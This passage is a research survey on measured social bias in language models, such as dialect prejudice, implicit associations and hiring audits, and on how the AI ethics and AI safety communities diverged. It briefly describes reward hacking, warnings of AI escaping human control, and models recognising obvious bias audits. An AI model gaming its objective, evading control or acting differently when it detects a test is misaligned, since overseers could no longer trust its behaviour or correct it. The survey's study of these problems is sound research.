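Later researchers tried to list the possible harms systematically. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023), by Renee Shelby and colleagues, reviewed 172 computing papers and sorted the harms into five types.

| Type of harm | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Demeaning, stereotyping or erasing a group | Stories in which every surgeon is a man |
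| Allocative | Loss of a resource or opportunity | A CV screener that rejects older applicants |
| Quality of service | A product that works less well for a group | Face analysis that fails on darker-skinned women |
| Interpersonal | Damage to people's relationships, privacy, health or control over their lives | A partner who uses an app to stalk someone |
| Social system | Damage to institutions, culture or the environment | Fabricated news that undermines an election |

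The classic fairness metrics fit only the allocative row well, although error rates can also measure quality of service. The last two rows go beyond discrimination because they include harms that affect everyone.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from language models*, a 2021 paper by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, widened the account further by listing 21 risks in six groups. The first group covered discrimination, exclusion and toxic language. The others covered leaks of private or dangerous information, misinformation, malicious use, harm from how people interact with chatbots, and effects on jobs, access and the environment.

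This framework covers both stereotypes and fraud campaigns, which helps companies that have to plan for both. But a list of harms does not rank them or explain their causes. A company can tick off "discrimination" after testing a chatbot for slurs, without considering how an employer will use the chatbot.

### Stochastic parrots and the production chain

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, traced harm to how developers build language models. Its argument concerns data, scale, cost and accountability, although the paper is widely known for the dispute at Google that ended with Gebru's departure.

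Bender and her co-authors argued that the size of a web sample does not guarantee its diversity, because some people write far more of the web than others. Developers had assumed that a large enough sample would represent everyone. The training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were aged 18 to 29. Cleaning the data can make the imbalance worse. A filter that deletes every page containing certain sexual words or slurs also deletes pages where gay and transgender people use those words about themselves.

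The paper cited an estimate that developing one model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. It asked whether people in the Maldives should bear the climate damage from ever larger English models when hardly anyone was building one for their language, Dhivehi. Later in 2021, David Patterson and colleagues at Google corrected the estimate, calculating that the true emissions were about 88 times lower. The question of who is harmed and who benefits does not depend on that number, and developers have since trained far larger models.

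The argument about accountability in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" starts from the title. A stochastic parrot combines words according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Readers still treat the result as if somebody meant it, though no author is accountable for it. A company also cannot answer for training data that nobody has read, so the paper advised developers to collect only as much as they can document. Later models reason far better than the parrot comparison suggests, but this does not weaken the paper's points about data, cost and documentation.

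Other work extended the account to the people and materials involved in building a model. In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour reading and labeling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Their labels helped OpenAI build a filter for toxic text. The filter reduced representational harm to users, but building it exposed the workers to the worst material. An audit of the finished chatbot would have recorded the benefit to users but not the workers' exposure.

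Estimates of energy use also depend on what the analyst counts. Sasha Luccioni and colleagues estimated that training the language model BLOOM emitted about 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide if they counted only the electricity that directly powered it, and about 50 tonnes if they included making the hardware and keeping it running.

Such work broadened the meaning of "harm" well beyond algorithmic discrimination. Low pay for data workers is a labour problem whether or not the chatbot treats any group worse. It also belongs in a structural account of discrimination when such burdens keep falling on people who are already disadvantaged, as they did in Kenya.

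### Dialect prejudice and human feedback

Early language models often produced openly bigoted text. Developers responded with alignment training, a form of post-training meant to make answers helpful and harmless. In a common version, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. This training might remove a prejudice or only stop the model from expressing it, and asking the model directly about a group cannot show which has happened.

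Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, looked for prejudice without mentioning race. *Nature* published the study that August as *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. They then gave twelve versions of five language models an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

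association = average of log [P(word | African American English) / P(word | standard English)]

If a model gives "lazy" a 2 per cent chance after the African American English version of a tweet and a 1 per cent chance after the other version, the ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is about 0.7. If the average of these logarithms across tweets is positive, the model associates the word more strongly with African American English.

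When asked openly about African Americans, GPT-4 favoured adjectives such as "passionate" and "intelligent". When given only text in the dialect, its top five adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". Across the models, the associations with the dialect were more negative than any stereotype recorded in a series of surveys of Americans since 1933. Tests with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and with deliberately garbled text suggested that a general dislike of non-standard writing could not fully explain the result.

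The prejudice also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted speakers of African American English 68.7 per cent of the time and speakers of standard English 62.1 per cent of the time. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 22.8 per cent of speakers of standard English. Because no court tries people this way, the figures show the direction of the prejudice but can't be used to predict real verdicts.

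Hofmann and colleagues examined what alignment had changed by comparing GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with its successor GPT-3.5, which was. They scored each model's five strongest adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked openly about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Given only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback greatly improved the models' overt answers but barely changed their dialect associations. The gap between the two grew, although the hidden prejudice did not measurably worsen. This is probably because raters and data filters had targeted overt racism, and nobody had tested for the hidden kind. Corrected word embeddings had kept much of their bias for a similar reason.

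Some later models still show dialect prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, gave the same tweets to Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini and asked for ratings on twelve traits. All three generally rated the standard English versions better. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated one tweet at a time, and larger when they rated both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average standardised difference grew by 52 per cent. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more bias than one who asks for separate scores. Some of the largest differences were in ratings of how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was, which are partly judgements of style.

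Making the subject explicit does not always reduce the bias a model shows. In the side-by-side test, naming the dialect made the bias worse in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when the text was merely written in it. Alignment may have reduced the bias models express when race is mentioned, but not when a dialect is.

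### Implicit associations

Psychologists use a similar distinction for people, many of whom reject a stereotype when asked but still make quicker associations that fit it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the best-known human test to eight aligned models, covering 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. A model receives a shuffled list of words and has to write one of two labels next to each. The score is:

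bias = (share of words with label A that fit its stereotype) + (share of words with label B that fit its stereotype) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 labelled seven school subjects "girl", of which five were humanities, and seven "boy", of which five were sciences. This gave a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, it put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Yet GPT-4 had passed the standard bias tests almost perfectly. When a question didn't give enough information to answer it, GPT-4 correctly declined to guess 98 per cent of the time.

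Bai and colleagues also wrote a decision task to match each stereotype. For example, GPT-4 invented profiles of a couple called Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. Across the eight models, 19 of the 21 topics showed bias in the word test, and 19 showed bias in the decisions. Prompts that produced more biased word lists also tended to produce more biased decisions. That link is weaker than it looks, because GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt and its decisions closely mirrored the word lists.

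*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 70B before and after alignment on matched prompts about black and white people. This isolated the effect of alignment better than the GPT-3 comparison could. An unbiased model would never agree with the stereotype in an open question, and would pair "black" with the negative option half the time in a word association.

| | Before alignment | After alignment |
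|---|---|---|
| Biased answers to open questions | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Biased word associations | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The 91.4 per cent looks like strong evidence that alignment makes implicit bias worse, but part of it may arise because "black" is also a colour word. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names that suggest race, such as DeShawn and Jake, the aligned model's biased associations fell to 38.5 per cent, below the neutral 50. They argue that the aligned model represents "black" in a bare word list as a colour, so the safeguards it has learned for race do not operate. In a smaller Llama model, they inserted the internal activity from a prompt that was plainly about race, and biased associations fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The flaw is real, but if their explanation is right, the 91.4 per cent is poor evidence of how the model would treat an applicant called DeShawn.

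Some newer models show less bias on the word test when they reason before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the test on fifteen of the stereotypes, with and without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.1's average score fell from 0.59 to 0.18 with reasoning. The score for OpenAI's models fell from 0.41 to 0.13, though that comparison used two different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Testing with reasoning switched off can therefore overstate the bias of a product that normally reasons before answering.

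Other tests give conflicting results on whether indirect questions reveal more bias. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) found more implicit than explicit bias in all eight open-weight models it tested, which anyone can download, but almost no difference in three closed models. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), hinting at a person's group drew about 40 per cent less bias than naming it. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet were the least biased models in that study.

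*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports some of the highest scores for recent models, 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. But its main test measured how strongly the models linked a Dutch street variety with names that suggest a migration background. A model could score highly by reflecting who tends to speak the variety, without associating those speakers with negative traits.

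Alignment has removed much open bias and some indirect bias. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) found that nearly all base models favoured the speaker's own group when completing sentences such as "We are…", but only some of the models with further training did. The claim that alignment merely hides bias is well supported for dialect bias in models from 2022 to 2024, but too strong as a general description of later models.

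### Hiring audits point in both directions

Hiring is the most heavily tested use, because researchers can copy a classic experiment on human employers. In that experiment, researchers send employers pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting race or sex, and count who gets called back. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of fourteen models 24,024 pairs of applications written for real American job adverts, with one name in each pair suggesting a black applicant and the other a white applicant. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

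Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5's answer was yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the black applicant in 443. The difference, 510 out of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants. A large experiment on American employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. Every later model showed either no clear racial gap or a gap in favour of black applicants. The table gives some of the results in percentage points.

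| Model | White rate minus black rate | Male rate minus female rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest preference for black applicants was 3.01 points, in Llama 3.1 8B, and the largest for women was 5.80, in Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suspect that alignment first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but GPT-3.5 is the only model in the study from 2023, so it is the only evidence of where the trend started.

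Other audits also found a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes David Rozado's audit of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly every model favoured women. The gaps can be much larger in realistic conditions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added details such as a company's name, its description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, always in favour of black and female applicants. Simple instructions to avoid bias had worked in plainer tests but failed in these.

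Models show a different pattern when they set pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 CVs and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Each model played both a regular recruiter and a senior expert, and in all ten combinations the average estimate was 1 to 3 per cent higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from wording, since the male versions used adjectives like "decisive" and the female versions used ones like "empathetic". With otherwise identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a recruiter, but in only one of four acting as an expert. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which two models preferred women when choosing whom to hire but offered them less when setting a salary.

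Averages can hide a disadvantaged subgroup here too. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study of about 361,000 CVs in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but black men lower ones. The exclusion rates that Bone and colleagues found show that age bias still disadvantages older applicants.

A preference for black or female applicants is still disparate treatment if it depends on the name alone, and Gao and colleagues reject it as unfair. Supporters of reparation might welcome a preference that favors these groups, but they wanted an open policy that the communities concerned help to lead, whereas nobody chose this preference or told applicants about it.

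The proposed repairs differ in whether they remove or strengthen a model's internal signal for race. Karvonen and Marks located the signals for race and sex and neutralised them, which usually cut the gap in interview rates to below 1 per cent and always to below 2.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening the signal for race. Both approaches can work, because a name on a CV already reveals race, while the word "black" in a list may not. A developer who removes the signal everywhere could weaken safeguards that depend on it.

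### Whether prompt tests predict real decisions

Almost all this evidence comes from researchers prompting models directly, and a model may behave differently inside an employer's software. Bai and colleagues concede that their decision tasks resemble the word test so closely that the results may not reflect ordinary use. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, the models gave one-word answers, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. Employers, however, may let a model reason, combine its score with other tests or have a recruiter read the result.

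Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, measured how much the design of a bias test affects its results. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the applicant's name. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found the same advantage in ratings, at about half its published size. Any ranking penalty in hiring was smaller than the original, and the lending and triage results were too imprecise to rule the penalty out. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic difference they measured.

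The models also identified obvious audits nearly every time. When two applications differed in only one detail, the models rated them as tied, whether the detail was race or a hobby. A tie may mean that the model is fair, or only that it detected that the applications were nearly identical. Real applicants always differ in more than one way, so an employer learns little from this result.

These weaknesses can make models look better or worse than they are. Dialect tests may exaggerate harm by giving a model nothing but dialect to judge by, while Karvonen and Marks found large gaps that simpler hiring tests had missed. An employer would therefore learn more from testing its whole screening process on its own vacancies, with realistic applications in varying order, than from a developer's general bias score. None of these audits followed real applicants to see who got the job.

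## How AI ethics and AI safety became separate research communities

The alignment training that removed much open bigotry from language models relies on a method that safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop in 2017. Many of the people who measured the remaining bias belong to a different community, AI ethics, which studies the harms AI systems do to people and groups. The two communities now test the same models, but they have different founders, funders and conferences, and often disagree about what counts as evidence.

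### Founders, money and evidence

AI ethics grew out of documented cases such as COMPAS and the face-analysis audits, while AI safety began with an argument about machines that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that an AI far more intelligent than people might escape human control and cause our extinction. In June 2016, a month after ProPublica published its COMPAS investigation, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of these worries into engineering problems, such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted.

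Members of the two communities can diagnose the same failure differently. A safety researcher would say the health algorithm that chose patients by predicted cost had the wrong objective. An ethics researcher might agree, but would also ask why hospitals spent less on black patients and who decided that cost was a good measure of need.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska et al., 2024) describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It formed from the early 2000s around ideas including effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future matter greatly in ethics. A typical recruit might join a student group, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follow the research on web forums and take a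 job at an AI company. Members also forecast when powerful AI will arrive and compete for research prizes. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to such causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when FTX went bankrupt later that year.

Ahmed and colleagues did not study AI ethics in as much depth as AI safety, so their account cannot show how much of this is unique to safety. Fairness researchers also have their own canon, favourite datasets and flagship conference. But they worked mostly through universities, whereas safety researchers developed and debated much of their work elsewhere. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that this freed safety researchers from academia's drawbacks but may have deprived them of some of its strengths.

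### Gebru and Mitchell leave Google

For a time, large technology companies also employed leading ethics researchers. Margaret Mitchell, one of the inventors of adversarial debiasing, and Timnit Gebru, co-author of *Gender Shades*, led Google's Ethical AI team. In late 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" or remove the names of Google staff from it. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and how, and said that if Google would not tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. In December Google ended her employment immediately. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

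Google dismissed Mitchell, another co-author of the paper, in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

The conflict was between researchers and their employer, and AI safety played little part in it, but it showed other ethics researchers how insecure a company job could be when their findings were unwelcome. In December 2021 Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with money from charitable foundations. TIME describes research there on both the industry's dependence on poorly paid workers and the ideologies of people trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Some safety researchers, by contrast, were gaining laboratories of their own. Dario Amodei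 and Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, helped found Anthropic the same year.

### The open letters of 2023

The division became a public quarrel after the release of ChatGPT. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter asking laboratories to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written. Nine days later the four replied. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as marking synthetic media, but said it drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing and toward imagined machine minds. They wanted rules requiring those companies to be transparent and accountable.

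Roytburg and Miller cite broad support for the proposed pause as evidence that both communities distrust unrestrained AI development. The reply suggests that the two sides agreed only on restraining the companies, and differed on why and how to do it.

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. A *Nature* editorial responded by urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on risk assessment, answers the editorial by arguing that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention.

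Some prominent figures openly ranked existential risk above harms such as bias. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, calling the prospect of smarter machines replacing us "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that other issues would cease to matter once everyone was extinct. Tegmark's point is true, but it does not settle how to divide money and attention while extinction is only a possibility.

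### The argument over ideology

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a more hostile explanation of these priorities. They use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents their 2024 paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas about intelligence and human improvement back to eugenics. They also argue that hopes of utopia and fears of apocalypse reinforce each other, because people who expect either from AGI have a reason to build it first.

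In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, yet both assume that AI will soon transform the world and that human minds are not unique. But many people accept one of the seven ideas without the others, and Brennan accuses Torres of treating them as a single creed. Torres has denied this, saying that an effective altruist who works only on global poverty would not count as TESCREAL.

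Brennan's main reply is that the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to threaten everyone's life within 30 years will worry about it whatever they think of the distant future. This is right if the risk is large, since nobody needs longtermism to worry about a 10 per cent risk of extinction, but values matter much more if the risk is tiny. If a project reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves 8,000 lives on average when we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and about 10 million when we also count 10 trillion possible future people. Longtermism can therefore make a minute risk look more urgent than almost anything else.

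An idea's origins cannot show whether a risk is real. They might help explain why a community overlooks certain harms, but only after someone establishes that it does. Two large studies of published research provide some evidence on whether it does.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers work across the divide. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 216 keywords and had a language model check the matches. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They scored each paper as follows:

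score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as pure safety, one with a score of 0 as pure ethics, and anything in between as mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5 per cent, were mixed. Roytburg and Miller then mapped the co-authorship ties among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers, and found that 83.1 per cent of ties joined two people in the same camp. If the same people had chosen collaborators without regard to camp, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

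The 83.1 per cent figure overstates the division. Just over half of the authors, 2,328 of 4,564, had a mixed record. The published percentages add up only if every author is placed in one of two camps, so the calculation must have assigned each of these mixed authors to one of them. The method also creates some of the separation, because an author's label depends on their papers, and co-authors share papers and so will often share a label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between papers and labels, so it cannot show how much of the separation that link caused.

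They also looked for people who connect the two communities. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results are about authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. The figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so the concentration comes mostly from the structure of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

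The length of co-authorship chains is a more useful sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were random. This gap is real but moderate, and it doesn't measure how much researchers read each other's work without writing together.

### What safety and ethics papers study

Silva and Oduro examined the content of the research by collecting 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, seven on machine learning or language processing and three on ethics. They used a language model to identify the papers mainly about safety or ethics from their titles and abstracts, and to record the methods those papers used and the harms they mentioned.

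The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). In 2025 safety overtook ethics, which had 1,213 papers. The general conferences published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers and 65.8 per cent of the ethics papers, so the two communities often publish in the same places even though they seldom write papers together.

Their evidence differs more than their venues do. A paper can count in several rows of this table.

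| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internal workings | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 11 per cent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics as research on harms to people and groups, and did not count a paper as mentioning such harm if it discussed only catastrophic risk. A paper about preventing human extinction could therefore count as mentioning no harm to people.

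Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none named black communities. This count also depends on the definitions, which assigned research on social bias in language models to ethics unless it treated the bias mainly as a safety problem for advanced models. Most papers on race therefore could not have counted as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer other evidence, the best of which is a separate record of the vocabulary each abstract used. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety. Even papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training harmed speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem.

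Silva and Oduro's narrow definition of safety also affects the totals. They followed the usage of frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI companies say which capabilities trigger which safeguards, and left out general work on reliability and explanation, which Roytburg and Miller included. Among papers in both studies, Silva and Oduro classed only 27 per cent of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety, while the two studies agreed on 81 per cent of the ethics papers.

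A language model labeled the papers, which adds further uncertainty. A second model's labels usually matched the first model's on whether a paper focused on race or mentioned social harm. They matched less reliably on whether safety or ethics was a main aim, with an agreement score of 0.46 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One of the researchers reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original label in 96. The models also processed only titles and abstracts, so the labels miss any discussion of race in the body of a paper.

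Catastrophic risks were also rare in these safety papers. Only 28, or 1.3 per cent, were mainly about deception by AI systems, methods for controlling them, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Most were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), attacks on models or alignment training. Researchers often publish work on catastrophic risk as company reports or preprints, which the study excluded. Still, the conference papers don't match the public image of safety as a field obsessed with extinction, or the field's claim to protect everyone from harm.

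### How far ethics research itself changed

The same data suggest that structural critics did not transform AI ethics into a field that relies less on metrics and more on the people affected. Of the ethics papers, 68.5 per cent still used automated metrics, and only 4.6 per cent were mainly about participation and power, a category that covers community-led design, data workers and perspectives from the global South. Fairness stayed near 40 per cent of ethics research throughout the six years.

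Earlier reviews of the specialist conferences found more change. Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022), in *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, read key parts of 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and AIES, another ethics conference. They called a paper concrete if it dealt with existing uses of a technology or with particular groups of people, and abstract if it relied on thought experiments or treated fairness mainly as mathematics. The share of concrete papers rose from 41 to 59 per cent. The share that mentioned no unequal impact on any group fell from 61 to 29 per cent, and the share that engaged substantially with such impacts rose from 12 to 37 per cent.

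Birhane and colleagues still considered most of the work shallow. In many papers, researchers used the COMPAS data to make predictions fairer without asking where the data came from, why police arrest some people more than others, or whether a better prediction would help anyone. A paper could therefore mention black defendants but leave out the history behind their arrest records.

*Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reviewed FAccT papers from the same four years and found that 69 per cent addressed fairness, mostly as differences in outcomes between groups. Among 75 papers that used ready-made datasets, 17 per cent used COMPAS. Only 23 of all the papers, about one in ten, collected original empirical data. But legal and social-science work was growing, as was attention to accountability.

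The shift towards structural explanations seems to have happened mainly at specialist conferences. Silva and Oduro found that governance, participation and accountability made up a good part of the ethics research at FAccT and AIES, while almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, were about privacy. These figures may slightly understate the shift, because a paper can use a metric to make a structural argument, as Kasy and Abebe did with jail time, but critics of metrics did not replace the researchers who use them.

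### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The best-known criticism of AI safety is that it draws talent, money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", in which equality is postponed until a speculative catastrophe has been dealt with.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint about distraction into two steps. Proponents must show that talk of extinction has some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that this effect distracts from present harms. Each step is open to doubt. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment need not reduce concern about bias. The argument is stronger when it concerns company executives, who could well delay rules on present dangers if they use distant ones to argue for self-regulation.

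Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about distraction in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 members of the public in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated various AI risks. The table shows how the headlines about a threat to humanity changed ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

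| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. That effect disappeared in the third experiment. The only clearly significant change was the rise of 0.18. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

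These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not distract people from bias, at least in the short term. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a participant can rate both risks higher but a funder has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

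Safety's rapid growth did not shrink ethics research overall, although ethics might have grown faster without it. Ethics papers rose from 4.6 per cent of all accepted papers in 2020 to 6.0 per cent in 2025, while the number of papers nearly quadrupled. At the general conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent in 2025, when safety's share was 6.4 per cent. Neither study measured grants, jobs or access to officials, where competition is probably most direct.

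Talk of extinction may not be the best way to get people's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that near-term harms, such as lost jobs, unstable relationships and poor mental health, raise concern more effectively. If campaigners stopped talking about extinction, attention would not necessarily shift to discrimination.

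### Whether anyone can act on systemic critique

Safety researchers and engineers complain in turn that systemic critique gives developers nothing to act on, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

Some people within AI ethics agree. Laufer and colleagues emailed 918 people connected with FAccT and received 60 replies, a response rate of 6.5 per cent. One respondent asked whether they wanted to be "a community of people that complains about stuff". Others reported disdain for engineers, or a divide between people who value gradual improvement and those who think only revolutionary change counts. But several made the opposite complaint, that researchers too readily improve a technology without asking whether anyone should use it. The response rate is too low to show how common these views are.

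The face-analysis audits and the study of the health algorithm both pointed to specific repairs, so the charge that ethics research doesn't say what to do is too broad for the field as a whole. It applies better to criticism of housing or the economy, but even there, telling developers not to build a system is a clear instruction, like the one Amsterdam's Participation Council gave about Smart Check.

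Much safety research is easy for companies to act on because it deals with models they control. This helps explain why they adopt it, but it does not show that the problems it addresses are more serious than those studied in AI ethics.

### Proposals to bring the communities together

Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and treats groups fairly. They also want conferences to hold joint sessions, use reviewers from both fields, and run workshops that require technical and social scientists to write together. Finally, they want researchers in both fields to exchange methods. Interpretability tools could help auditors find the source of a bias, and participatory methods from ethics research could help decide which human values a model should follow.

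Exchanging methods has the best evidence behind it, since Karvonen and Marks have already used interpretability to reduce bias in hiring decisions. A shared benchmark is harder to design, because someone would have to choose a fairness metric and decide how much unfairness a gain in security could justify. Joint conferences would help people meet but would not resolve disagreements about which risks to fund first.

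Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the definition should change instead, so that AI safety includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whether the harm is a biased loan decision or a global catastrophe. On this view, discrimination researchers have been doing AI safety all along. The definition would remove a reason for excluding them from grants and institutions with "safety" in their names, but funders would still need another way to choose between a study of loans and a study of biological weapons.

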